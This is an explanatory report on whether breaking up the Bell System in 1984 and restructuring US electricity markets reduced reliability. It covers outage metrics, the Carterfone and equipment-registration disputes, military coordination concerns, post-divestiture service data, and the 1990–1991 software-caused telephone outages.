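# Did breaking up infrastructure monopolies make those systems less reliable?

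## What was broken up, and how is reliability measured?

For most of the twentieth century, a single company ran most of the telephone network in the United States, and regulated local monopolies supplied most of the electricity. An antitrust settlement broke up the telephone monopoly on 1 January 1984. Starting in the mid-1990s, about half the states opened their power industries to competition. Defenders of both monopolies had warned that the networks would fail.

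On the whole, breaking up the monopolies did not make these systems less reliable. Neither telephone service after 1984 nor electricity in the restructured states shows a general decline caused by the break-up. There were serious failures, especially California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, and in both industries public rules had to govern work that the monopolies had once coordinated by internal command or voluntary cooperation.

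### The telephone break-up

The Bell System consisted of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and the companies it owned: 22 local telephone companies, a long-distance division, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research company Bell Laboratories. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one company owns successive stages of supply. *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (Gilroy, 1984) reports that in 1983 the Bell System had $150 billion in assets, more than any other corporation in the world, along with almost a million employees and 87 million telephone lines.

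The Department of Justice sued AT&T in November 1974, charging that it used its monopoly to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment. The two sides settled in January 1982, Judge Harold Greene approved an amended version that August, and the split took effect on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept long distance, manufacturing and Bell Laboratories. Seven independent regional companies, each with more than 10 million lines, took over the local telephone companies.

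The local line into a home remained a monopoly. The decree, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), limited the local companies to regulated natural-monopoly service, which one firm can supply more cheaply than several. It barred them from offering long-distance service or making equipment, and required them to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's.

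Some central coordination survived the breakup. AT&T had to provide the local companies with research, manufacturing and support on a priority basis until September 1987. The seven regional companies also shared a research and engineering company, soon known as Bellcore, which was their single point of contact for national emergencies. Bellcore was expected to employ about 8,000 people by the end of 1984.

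### The electricity break-up

Borenstein and Bushnell (2015), in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, divide electricity supply into four activities: generation in power plants, transmission over high-voltage lines, distribution over local wires, and retailing, which covers buying the power, setting rates and billing. In the mid-1990s, most Americans got all four from one investor-owned utility, a private company with a protected territory and prices set by a state commission. Borenstein and Bushnell write that these utilities supplied more than 75 percent of the power that reached final customers. Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007), in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, put the share at over 90 percent, which seems too high because city-owned and cooperative utilities also had many customers.

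Restructuring, as the reform is usually called, came state by state between 1995 and 2002 and stalled after California's crisis. By 2000 almost half the states had passed laws letting customers choose their power supplier. Utilities in those states sold much of their generating fleet, some because legislators or regulators required it, and new independent companies built plants with no guarantee of recovering the cost. Independent producers generated 1.6 percent of the country's electricity in 1997, 25 percent in 2002 and just under 35 percent in 2012. The Northeast and Illinois moved almost entirely to independent generation, while the Southeast and much of the Pacific Northwest kept the old arrangement.

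Here too the wires stayed monopolies. No state built a second set of local lines to compete with the first, and transmission lines remained regulated. But in much of the country, independent system operators, non-profit bodies that own neither lines nor plants, took control of access to the transmission lines. They also took over scheduling power plants and balancing supply with demand second by second. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees these bodies and still regulates wholesale prices, so "deregulated" is a poor description even of the states that went furthest.

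Vertical separation puts successive stages of a service in the hands of different firms, whereas horizontal separation divides one stage among firms that compete for the same customers. The telephone break-up was vertical. The decree did not specify how many owners the local companies should have. AT&T's plan grouped them into seven, each with its own territory, so a household in Chicago could not switch to the local company in New York. Electricity restructuring was both vertical and horizontal, since it separated power plants from the wires and then made many plant owners compete with one another.

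A vertical split replaces instructions within one company with contracts or rules between two, and the risk is that nobody coordinates the two. Competition creates a separate risk that firms will skimp on maintenance or spare capacity, though it may equally push them to run their plants better.

### Measuring reliability

Reliability means a service works when customers want it. The simplest measure is availability, the share of time the service is working. A service with 99.999 percent availability is down for about five minutes a year, and one with 99.93 percent is down for about 368 minutes, a little over six hours.

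Both percentages come from the telephone industry. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported that the American telephone network averaged better than 99.999 percent availability between April 1992 and March 1994. The lower figure was Bellcore's objective for local networks. AT&T expected more of a single switch, the machine that connects calls. It was supposed to be down for at most two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year.

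These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a failure. Kuhn used reports that companies had to file only for outages affecting more than 30,000 customers, so his data leave out smaller failures, such as a severed cable on one street. He also measured damage in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage, and his categories total about 17 billion over the two years. If the country had roughly 150 million lines, that is nearly an hour per line per year. This figure is too high, because the reports counted everyone served by an overloaded facility, including people who were not trying to call. Excluding overloads leaves about half an hour per line per year, which is still several times what 99.999 percent allows.

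The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the average number of minutes a customer goes without power in a year. Electric utilities calculate it by dividing the total customer-minutes without power by the number of customers they serve. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the average number of interruptions per customer. Neither index counts momentary interruptions, but countries use different cutoffs for these. The American engineering standard sets the cutoff at five minutes, which the Canadian Electricity Association's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)* describes as too long for Canada and many other places.

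An invented utility with 1,000 customers shows the arithmetic. Suppose it has three interruptions in a year.

| Event | Customers affected | Minutes | Customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch falls on a line | 200 | 90 | 18,000 |
| Transformer fails | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Car hits a pole | 50 | 240 | 12,000 |
| Total | 750 | | 45,000 |

SAIDI is 45,000 customer-minutes divided by 1,000 customers, or 45 minutes, and SAIFI is 750 customer interruptions divided by 1,000 customers, or 0.75. The average interruption lasted an hour. If a regional grid failure also blacks out all 1,000 customers for six hours, SAIDI rises to 405 minutes and SAIFI to 1.75. That failure adds 360 minutes to SAIDI, eight times as much as the year's other interruptions combined.

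For this reason the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the U.S. energy statistics agency, publishes the indices with and without "major events", mostly severe storms. EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* gives a national SAIDI for 2024 of 611 minutes with major events and 126 without. Utilities define major events differently. Those that follow the engineering standard exclude any day whose SAIDI passes a threshold calculated from the previous five years, while others decide for themselves which events were major.

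Both versions mainly measure the reliability of local wires. Local distribution accounts for 80 percent of customer interruptions, according to the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes and enforces standards for the bulk power system, which consists of power plants and high-voltage lines. Massachusetts utilities generally leave generation and transmission failures out of the calculation, according to the Massachusetts Grid Modernization Advisory Council (2025). But restructuring changed who owned power plants and who controlled transmission, not who owned the local wires. SAIDI may therefore rise for reasons unrelated to restructuring, or stay flat despite problems that restructuring caused.

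### Adequacy and safety

Resource adequacy, having enough generating capacity to meet peak demand, needs its own measures. Planners often start with the reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity exceeds peak demand. A region with peak demand of 1,000 megawatts and 1,150 megawatts of capacity has a margin of 15 percent. Planners also estimate how often supply will fall short, and the traditional American target is no more than one day in ten years.

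Engineers want more from a grid than adequacy. NERC's *Definition of "Adequate Level of Reliability"* (2008) also includes limiting the spread of cascading outages, in which one failure triggers the next, and restoring the system promptly after a collapse.

A power shortage can be a serious planning failure and still add very little to SAIDI. Suppose that once in ten years an operator runs short of power and has to shed load, deliberately cutting off a tenth of its customers for two hours so that the whole grid does not collapse. That averages 12 minutes per customer over the decade, or 1.2 minutes a year. If the same thing happened every year, the region would miss the one-day-in-ten-years target tenfold, but its annual SAIDI would rise by only 12 minutes, less than an ordinary run of bad weather can add.

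Safety, unlike reliability, concerns harm to people and property, and its measures are accidents, injuries, deaths and the chance of a catastrophe. A utility that switches off a line in high wind to avoid starting a fire makes its service less reliable but its neighbours safer. Availability that is excellent for a telephone network can be deadly in the computers that fly some aircraft. Kuhn notes that a few seconds' failure in flight software can destroy the plane, whereas a telephone network can usually route calls around a failed switch.

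### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing outages before and after a break-up is misleading because other things changed at the same time.

Weather can outweigh every other influence on outage figures. In South Carolina, the average customer lost power for 167 minutes in 2023 and 3,136 minutes in 2024. Hurricane Helene accounts for most of the increase, and the state's power industry was not reorganised in between. Excluding major events, the figure fell slightly, from 126 minutes to 118. Nationally, EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) attributes most year-to-year differences in time without service to major events.

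Sirbu, Greenwald and colleagues, in *Advances in Network Technology*, warn against crediting the telephone break-up with every innovation that followed it. The regional companies had almost no lines on digital switches at the start of 1984 and more than 36 percent by 1989. The break-up probably sped up that conversion, but Western Electric had already spent over a billion dollars developing a digital switch by 1983, so much of the conversion would have happened anyway. If digital switches changed how often telephones failed, only part of that change is due to the break-up.

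Late reporting requirements also make it harder to compare reliability before and after the breakups. When GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined major telephone outages in 1990 and 1991, it had to send the companies a questionnaire because no one, including the Federal Communications Commission, knew how often such outages occurred. The commission began requiring reports in 1992, so no official count of large outages spans the 1984 breakup of AT&T. EIA's national SAIDI series starts in 2013, more than a decade after the wave of electricity restructuring ended.

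Comparing states with one another avoids some of these problems but introduces others. States did not restructure at random, since the regions that resisted had some of the lowest electricity prices in the country in 1997. Restructuring was also a matter of degree, since several states that never seriously considered breaking up their utilities later joined a system operator. Demand and fuel prices changed everywhere at the same time. Borenstein and Bushnell found that electricity rates rose in both regulated and restructured states, and that natural gas prices and new technology had a far larger effect than restructuring did.

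Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the reform, known as the counterfactual. Fabrizio and colleagues, who studied the cost of running power plants, call constructing it "crucial, but difficult", and their estimated savings roughly doubled depending on the comparison group. Plants in restructured states cut labour and other non-fuel costs by 3 to 5 percent relative to other investor-owned plants, but by 6 to 12 percent relative to government and cooperative plants.

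A study of reliability should compare the reformed systems with similar ones that kept their monopolies, used the same equipment, and faced the same storms and fuel prices. Reliability in the two groups should have followed similar trends before the reform. The measure has to count the same things throughout, under the same reporting rules, and cover the part of the system that the reform changed. Excluding every major weather event would hide the fragility of a poorly maintained grid, while including them all could let one hurricane determine the result.

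We can learn little about the largest blackouts from even a careful statistical study, because there have been so few. Researchers instead have to reconstruct each one to work out which line failed, which plants stood idle, who had the duty to act, and whether an integrated monopoly would have acted differently in the same position.

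## What did the telephone monopoly's defenders say would go wrong?

Any phone in the country could reach any other over shared wires and switches, so a fault in one place could disrupt service somewhere else. AT&T defended its monopoly by arguing that whoever was responsible for the whole network therefore had to control every part of it, from the handset at one end of a call to the handset at the other. People in the industry called this end-to-end responsibility.

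In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator of interstate telephone service, ruled on whether customers could connect their own equipment to the telephone network. The ruling, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), records AT&T's claim that it needed "absolute control over the quality, installation, and maintenance of all parts". AT&T said outside equipment would divide responsibility, leaving nobody able to ensure that each part worked. It also said outside equipment would slow progress, because a firm that sold telephones would resist any improvement to the network that made its products obsolete.

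Defense Department officials argued that without one company planning and running the network, the country could not count on its communications in a war or a disaster.

These warnings were first tested on customers' equipment, because the FCC opened that market years before the break-up. The military warning could be tested only after 1984.

### The ban on customers' equipment

AT&T's tariff, the schedule of prices and conditions it filed with its regulator, barred customers from attaching any device the company had not supplied. AT&T applied this rule even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fastened over the mouthpiece. In 1956 a federal appeals court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T revised the tariff, but still barred customers from connecting outside devices to the network.

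The Carterfone, which Thomas Carter of Dallas began selling in 1959, connected telephone calls to two-way radios. An operator at the radio's base station placed an ordinary telephone handset in the device's cradle, and the device relayed the voices without being wired to the telephone line. Carter's company had sold about 3,500 by 1966, while telephone companies warned customers that using one violated the tariff. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the courts referred the tariff question to the FCC.

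The FCC's hearing examiner found the device harmless and said the companies could not keep prohibiting it. But he would have kept the general ban because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The commissioners struck down the whole ban. They said nobody had shown that the risk was substantial, and that a telephone system did not need a single supplier any more than a space probe did.

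Telephone companies could still exclude devices that caused actual harm and set reasonable technical standards for the rest. If a company improved its network, it could revise the standards, and sellers and owners of outside equipment would have to comply or disconnect. The commission's answer to both of AT&T's objections was that published standards could serve the same purposes as the company's ownership of the equipment.

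### From protective boxes to registration

AT&T responded with new tariffs that took effect in January 1969. Customers could now attach their own equipment, but only through a protective device that the telephone company built and leased. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of these devices.

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether such protection was necessary. The panel's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), supported AT&T on the danger. Uncontrolled connection would be harmful, the panel concluded, and the limits that the tariffs placed on signals had a sound technical basis. It examined four hazards:

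- voltages high enough to be dangerous
- electrical imbalance in the line
- signals that were too strong
- faulty control signals, which tell the network's switches what to do

The panel found that the network could rely on either AT&T's protective devices alone or a programme of standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. Either would work because engineers could describe the hazards and safeguards explicitly enough for people with ordinary technical skills to act on them. The panel did not conclude that the telephone company had to own the equipment, and it said the choice between the two approaches depended on economic and social questions outside its study.

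The panel included vice presidents from Bell Laboratories and AT&T, as well as members from computer companies, other telephone companies, universities and government, so its finding that certification would be enough is hard to dismiss as the work of AT&T's opponents. But some of the panel's evidence of danger came from the industry. When AT&T's lawyers relied on the report at the antitrust trial a decade later, Judge Greene noted that nobody had yet examined the report's reliability.

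In October 1975 the FCC chose certification through a registration programme, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). A manufacturer registered each model, rather than each telephone, by showing that it met technical specifications for safe operation without a protective device. Customers could then plug it straight into the network. They could still use an unregistered model if they connected it through the telephone company's device. The rules also covered equipment that the telephone companies supplied, although the FCC exempted almost all the equipment they already had.

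Telephone companies and state regulators fought the programme. The regulators had a financial interest in the outcome because income from leased equipment and long-distance calls helped keep local rates low. Manufacturers could have built in their own protective circuits from June 1976, but AT&T's appeal led the FCC to postpone that date to June 1977, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in March 1977, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

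The argument for end-to-end responsibility came up once more in 1977, when the chairman of United Telecommunications, a telephone company outside the Bell System, proposed that every basic line keep one telephone that the local company owned and maintained. The FCC rejected the idea in August 1978.

### Did outside equipment harm the network?

State regulators tried to prove that customers' equipment had worsened telephone service. They studied 1,523 cases of trouble with this equipment, using data from AT&T, and announced in April 1973 that it had. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. This evidence is useful, but it dates from when AT&T still required protective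 devices, so it cannot show what would have happened without them.

Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, summarised the government's evidence at the antitrust trial that AT&T had never found empirical support for its claim that the protective devices were necessary. The telephone companies did not use them when they installed identical equipment that Western Electric had bought from the same outside manufacturers. Some of the devices also made calls sound worse. By 1971 AT&T's own engineers had proposed a certification programme, but the company opposed it out of concern for its revenue and market position.

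Greene was ruling on AT&T's request to dismiss the case and was weighing only the government's evidence. AT&T's lawyers had got the government's witnesses to concede that substandard equipment could cause harm. Greene accepted this but pointed out that "harm" covered everything from excess voltage to barely audible noise. He also noted that some equipment outside Bell's control had always been attached to the network, apparently without causing substantial harm. The two sides settled before he reached a final judgment.

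A 1974 case shows why the network still needed standards. The Phonemate Corporation wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries. The FCC sided with the company, assuming that four batteries could not harm a telephone network, but the machine could because Phonemate had designed it badly. Phonemate and AT&T settled by putting AT&T-supplied protective circuitry inside every machine. Customers would never have noticed the circuitry, and it did not require AT&T to own the machines.

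After two decades of direct connection, the FCC loosened its control further. In 2000 it proposed "a diminished role for the government" in approving equipment, while keeping the goal of preventing harm to the network. That November it handed both the writing of technical criteria and the approval of equipment to private bodies, a change set out in *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001). Registration continued, and the FCC concluded that the new arrangement would not measurably increase the possibility of harm.

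A regulator's judgment about its own rules is weaker evidence than a count of damaged lines and injured repair crews before and after 1977. Still, AT&T had predicted serious trouble, and by 2000 the FCC saw so little that it was willing to reduce its role. The danger the panel described was real, but standards seem to have contained it.

The other prediction, that independent manufacturers would hold back improvements, also fared badly. The regional companies moved rapidly to digital switches after 1984, while customers could buy their telephones from anyone. Some improvements might have come sooner under a monopoly, but makers of handsets and answering machines did not stop the network from changing.

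### Rival long-distance carriers

AT&T used similar arguments against companies that wanted to connect their long-distance lines to its network. In May 1974 it excluded satellite carriers from certain connections, saying that a "double hop" would cause delays and echoes on calls. Four months later, the FCC ordered AT&T to make the connections. At the trial, witnesses testified that the technical objections were unfounded, and Greene wrote that the evidence so far made a double hop seem a remote possibility.

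AT&T's lawyers also objected more broadly that if the company had to treat every carrier as it treated its own long-distance department, it could not meet all their conflicting demands at once and would end up coordinating with none of them. Greene agreed that the law did not require absolute equality where it was impractical, but he left it to AT&T to prove that its unequal treatment was reasonable. The settlement ended the trial before he ruled on that question, and the decree required equal connections anyway, so the quality of telephone service after 1984 became a test of the lawyers' warning.

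### The Defense Department takes AT&T's side

Military officials had supported the monopoly since the 1950s. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Greene recounted what followed in his opinion on the later settlement, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983), drawing on a congressional investigation. In 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories met the Secretary of Defense to ask for help suspending the case until the Korean War ended, but the Attorney General refused. The next year AT&T urged the Defense Department to intercede again.

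Defense Secretary Charles Wilson then sent the Attorney General a letter that AT&T had prepared. It warned that separating Western Electric from AT&T would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" on which critical defence projects depended. The case was settled in 1956, and AT&T kept Western Electric.

By 1981 the stakes looked higher. The military leased most of its domestic circuits from commercial companies, and that October President Reagan announced that the communications system for controlling nuclear forces "must be foolproof". Earlier that year, with the second antitrust case already at trial, the Defense Department had studied what a break-up would mean for national security. Its officials wrote that defence needs required the Bell System to remain "a regulated ... monopoly" that planned, designed and operated the network nationwide, and that the Justice Department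 did not understand how the network worked or responded to emergencies.

AT&T offered the study in court as an admission by its opponent, the United States, which included the Defense Department. Greene held a hearing on how the study had come about and ruled on 20 August in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. AT&T's staff had not drafted the study, but they had attended at least three meetings, handed over a box of materials and given their opinions on the effects of various forms of break-up. When they reviewed it, they said they were well satisfied.

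Greene found that the department had relied "almost entirely" on AT&T for the technical portions. Nobody at the Defense Communications Agency seemed to have the skills to check the data, and nobody higher up made a substantial effort to check it. Officials passed the study on to the Secretary of Defense and then to the President.

Greene still admitted the study as evidence. Most of it consisted of the Defense Department's opinions, and he found that the department would have expressed them even without AT&T's material, since it had apparently held them since at least 1956. He gave the study less weight than he would have given an independent one, but said its technical information and conclusions were not necessarily wrong. He did not blame AT&T, which had answered a request for help, but wrote that the department employees involved could not "be exculpated so easily".

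The history of Wilson's letter weakens Greene's reason for admitting the study. Greene took the Defense Department's position in 1956 as a sign that its view was its own, but AT&T had written the most prominent statement of that position. Defense officials may well have believed it. Still, for almost thirty years the department, the government's main independent witness for the monopoly, had relied on AT&T for its facts, because few people outside the Bell System knew the network well enough to dispute them.

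### What happened to military communications

As the break-up approached, George Bolling, an Army colonel who had managed military communications, restated the warning in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983). He wrote that AT&T had served as almost everybody's manager, engineer and repairer. He thought losing the one organisation that could assure service from user to user mattered more than the extra cost. The general who wrote the foreword was more hopeful, and suggested that a competitive market might make strategic communications better than ever.

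Sixteen months after the split, an Army War College student paper, *Learning to Live With Divestiture* (Rudigier, 1985), reported that the lead time for a military order of long-distance service had risen from 30 days to 160, because responsibilities had shifted and several companies now had to do what one had done before. The companies were reducing the backlog, but it remained a serious problem. When a circuit failed, officials also had to work out which supplier was at fault.

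Rudigier gave no source for the two figures, which measure how quickly the military could get new circuits, not how often existing ones failed. The break-up was also not the only cause of the confusion. In January 1983, a year before the split, the FCC had barred AT&T's long-distance company from supplying equipment on customers' premises, so the military would have had to deal with more suppliers even without the break-up.

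The line "No one is in charge" in Rudigier's paper refers to a separate problem, the overlapping and badly defined duties of federal agencies. Rudigier was quoting Robert Reinman, a colonel who had written about the government's own emergency planning, and applied the remark to 1983, "the first year of divestiture", although the Bell System did not split until 1 January 1984. The National Communications System had been trying to coordinate the agencies since 1963, but it had too little money and staff until 1981. AT&T's control of the network may have let the government neglect this problem for years, and the break-up made it urgent.

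The government responded quickly with an executive order on 3 April 1984. The order strengthened the National Communications System and required it to create a National Coordinating Center, where the government and the industry would work together to restore service in a crisis. Twelve companies and industry bodies, including AT&T and its rival MCI, sent representatives, who had computer terminals connected to their own companies' operating centres. The Center helped in more than forty cases in its first year. Its members also drew up plans for specific disasters, such as a California earthquake, and ran exercises to test them.

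Rudigier wrongly credited the same order with creating the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of up to 30 senior industry executives who advised the President. Reagan had set up the committee by a separate order in September 1982, a month after Greene approved the settlement, so part of the replacement for AT&T's coordinating role was in place more than a year before the breakup.

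Officials chose to have a single company manage the most sensitive systems. At the request of the Defense Department and other agencies, AT&T asked the FCC for an exemption from the commission's equipment rule, and from January 1985 the company could again take end-to-end responsibility for 21 systems, including alert networks for nuclear forces, the national airspace system and the Emergency Broadcast System. The exemption was a concession to the monopoly's defenders, who had said that someone had to answer for the whole circuit, but it did not require one company to own the rest of the country's telephones.

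The warning about coordination came partly true. The break-up brought delays and confusion, and the government had to create new bodies to do some of AT&T's former work. But Rudigier reported no emergency in which the divided network failed, though one year was a short test and did not include a war. He thought competition had made the network more robust, since rival satellite, microwave and fibre-optic routes offered more ways around a break.

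Rudigier was less sure about the strength of the network's buildings and equipment. Under the monopoly, AT&T had often built more solidly than ordinary service required, reinforcing key switching centres, and had recovered the cost through regulated telephone rates. Competitors offering cheap service now put that spending under pressure. The routes that competition added would be useful in a crisis only if the networks could work together. The rest of the industry had followed the Bell System's technical practices, and nothing was guaranteed to replace them. He recommended that the government write guidance on common standards and itself pay for reinforced facilities and alternate routes.

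## Did telephone service become less reliable after 1984?

Home telephone service in the United States remained about as reliable for the rest of the 1980s as it had been under the Bell System. Then several large failures in 1990 and 1991 cut off millions of people at a time, and some officials concluded that competition had made the network fragile. Evidence about routine service has to be considered separately from evidence about large failures, because a company can respond promptly to repair calls for years and still have an outage that cuts off a whole region.

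### Everyday service

Service had sometimes worsened under the Bell System too. In the late 1960s, demand in some large cities exceeded forecasts, and customers had to wait for a dial tone. The FCC began tracking ten measures of service in the affected cities and later turned them into a national survey. It stopped updating the survey in 1981, so no national series covers the years both before and after the break-up.

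Some state regulators kept their own records. Curry examined ten years of Southwestern Bell's results in Texas, up to 1988, and found that the break-up had no significant effect on them. The company filled a slowly rising share of orders within five days. Operators' answering times showed no trend between 1983 and 1985. After the company began replacing a troublesome type of buried cable in 1979, repair crews restored a growing share of dead lines within eight working hours. The rate of trouble reports improved sharply in 1984, but only because it was calculated differently. New rules on customers' equipment took many faults out of the count, and the company changed the base of the rate at the same time.

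Lawrence Cole of GTE, the largest telephone company outside the Bell System, was less sure about the Texas charts. He pointed to a steep but brief drop in the series on orders just before the break-up, and to a possible rise in slow operator answers from mid-1984. He did not attribute either change to the break-up, since other reforms happened in the same years. GTE's customers grew unhappier with their bills in 1985 and 1986, when local and long-distance charges had to appear separately. After the company studied what confused people and changed the bills, the complaints faded.

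Long-distance service changed the most in 1984, but the evidence on its reliability is the weakest. AT&T gave regulators no useful figures that covered the years both before and after the break-up.

The FCC started a new national programme after the split. Jonathan Kraushaar, an FCC analyst, compared the results of 18 local Bell companies in the first half of 1988 with their results for 1985. For each measure, he gave a company plus one if the result had improved, minus one if it had worsened, and zero if it had not changed or the data were missing.

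| Measure | Companies that improved | Companies that got worse | No change or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Offices meeting the dial-tone target | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Orders completed on time | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Transmission quality | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Calls completed | 8 | 1 | 9 |

When Kraushaar penalised companies for missing data, the number with improved satisfaction fell only to 15.

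Comparing each company with itself was sensible, because the companies defined their measures differently. But the scoring counted a tiny gain as much as a large loss and gave all five measures the same weight. Other contributors, Thomas Buzas, Sanford Berg and John Lynch, objected to both choices. They had asked regulators and telephone company staff in Florida to judge 38 service standards, and the most important standard received 130 times the weight of the least important. They still thought that quality had probably not deteriorated.

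The index's baseline is a worse problem because it dates from the year after the break-up. If service had collapsed in 1984 and partly recovered by 1988, the index would have shown an improvement. The Texas record makes such a collapse unlikely, at least in that state.

On average nationally, the companies completed slightly fewer household orders by the promised date, while satisfaction, transmission quality, dial-tone speed and call completion all improved. Kraushaar suggested that the companies might be managing staff and equipment differently. New switches improved the measures that depended on machines, but technicians still had to install telephones.

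### Service under price caps

The regional companies remained monopolies in local service, but in 1991 the FCC began regulating many of their charges with price caps rather than limits on profit. A price cap limits what a company may charge but lets it keep much of what it saves, which makes cutting the repair budget more tempting. Kraushaar explains in *Quality-of-Service Measurement and the Federal Communications Commission* that concern about such cuts, together with the large failures of 1990 and 1991, led the FCC to collect more data.

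*Update on Quality of Service for the Local Operating Companies* (Kraushaar 1996) tracks the share of satisfied residential customers at the seven regional companies. The average fell from 94.5 percent in early 1987 to 93.7 percent in early 1995, but a change in reporting in 1991 makes the two figures hard to compare.

Satisfaction levels at the individual companies diverged. At Ameritech, in the Midwest, satisfaction rose from 94.7 percent to 99.0 percent. At NYNEX, which served New York and New England, it fell from 93.6 percent to 84.3 percent, mostly between late 1992 and early 1993. Kraushaar thought the gap between NYNEX and the others was too large to be a quirk of the surveys.

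The break-up is unlikely to have directly caused the drop, since NYNEX had already been independent for nine years. Kraushaar linked rising complaints about some companies to unexpected growth, job cuts and consolidation. US West, for example, was merging 265 customer service centres into 13. Skilled technicians often chose not to move, and the company missed more installation and repair appointments.

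Kraushaar's *Quality of Service for the Local Operating Companies* (1998) reported that complaint rates varied widely among local telephone companies in 1995. NYNEX drew 924 residential complaints per million lines and US West 953, compared with 50 at Bell Atlantic and about 12 at Pacific Telesis. Service in New York and New England later improved on some measures as capital spending there rose, but Ameritech's complaints kept growing through 1997.

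Price caps may have encouraged cost-cutting, but some companies maintained good service under the same federal system while others did not, so managers' decisions evidently mattered too. The break-up had given those decisions to seven separate managements. Cole had already asked whether service ratings would diverge without the Bell System's central administration, and in the 1990s they did.

### The crash of January 1990

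AT&T's long-distance calls passed through 114 large computerised switches. A separate signalling network carried the messages that set up calls and showed which switches could accept traffic. In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into every switch.

Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, quotes the explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave to a trade journal. The trouble began on the afternoon of 15 January:

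1. Equipment attached to a switch in New York developed a fault. The switch stopped accepting calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and it sent the other switches a message to that effect.
2. The New York switch recovered and began sending out calls. Under the old software it would also have sent a message that it was working again, and the other switches would have checked. Under the new software, the arrival of a call was the only sign.
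3. A switch that received such a call began updating its records to show New York back in service.
4. A second call arrived before the update had finished. The new software mishandled it, and the receiving switch shut itself down to contain the problem.
5. That switch soon recovered and began sending out its own calls, which caused the same failure in the switches connected to it.

*All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper, reconstructs the faulty code and traces the error to a single misplaced "break" command. When two messages arrived less than a hundredth of a second apart, the command made the program skip the second message and go on to its next task, which overwrote data the switch needed. Each switch had a backup processor, but it ran the same software and failed in the same way. Burke agrees with Seese about the chain reaction but gives a different trigger for the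 first reset, a routine test showing that the New York switch was near its load limit.

The network kept failing for nine hours, and about half the calls placed through AT&T did not connect. Burke puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million. Engineers finally reduced the load on the signalling network, which gave the switches time to finish resetting.

The break-up had little to do with the fault. AT&T had kept its long-distance network, its factories and Bell Laboratories, so it still had the end-to-end control that the monopoly's defenders had wanted. That control also allowed one error to reach every switch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990), the error was in a feature that AT&T had added as a backup.

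Competition let some customers get around the failure. AT&T carried about two-thirds of the country's long-distance traffic, but its rivals Sprint and MCI kept working, and customers who knew the right access number could place calls through either of them. AT&T's operators at first refused to give out those numbers, and the company's chairman, Robert Allen, admitted that this had made matters worse. If AT&T had still carried almost every long-distance call, most customers would have had no other carrier to use.

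### The failures of 1991

The next summer's failures hit local companies. On 26 June 1991, 5 million Bell Atlantic customers in and around Washington, D.C., lost service for eight hours, and 3 million Pacific Bell customers in the Los Angeles area lost it for three hours. Pittsburgh lost service for six hours on 1 July and for three more the next day. San Francisco had a four-minute outage.

Both companies used signalling computers from DSC Communications, a Texas manufacturer. The Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) reported that a DSC programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D in a line of code meant to correct an earlier mistake. Zubairi, in *To Test or Not to Test the Software*, reprints a newspaper account in which a DSC vice president told Congress that three binary digits were wrong. The two explanations agree if the line was in hexadecimal, the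 base-16 notation programmers often use, because the hexadecimal digits 6 and D differ by three binary digits.

DSC's computers were supposed to route calls around minor faults. With the bad code, they responded to such faults by sending many false messages, which crowded out the messages that routed calls. DSC normally tested new software for four months, but it had skipped the tests because the change was so small. It had sent the change to five of the seven regional companies.

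These outages fit the warnings about divided responsibility better than AT&T's crash did. An outside supplier made the mistake, and its customers installed the software without catching it. But a single company might not have done better. AT&T tested its own software thoroughly in 1989, missed the fault that later caused its crash, and then installed the software across its entire long-distance network.

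The break-up made it harder to restore service in some cases. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that Reagan set up, gave two examples in its *Report on the Likelihood of a Widespread Telecommunications Outage* (1997). In 1991 Bell Atlantic asked Bellcore, the regional companies' shared research company, to help restore part of the network serving the mid-Atlantic states. Bellcore worried that physical repairs might count as manufacturing, which the break-up decree did not allow it to do. After Hurricane Hugo disrupted South Carolina's private telephone network, BellSouth sought permission to carry the state's emergency calls over long distances, and the Justice Department took a year to endorse the request. The committee's members had a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but the examples are specific, and an integrated Bell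 System would not have faced either problem.

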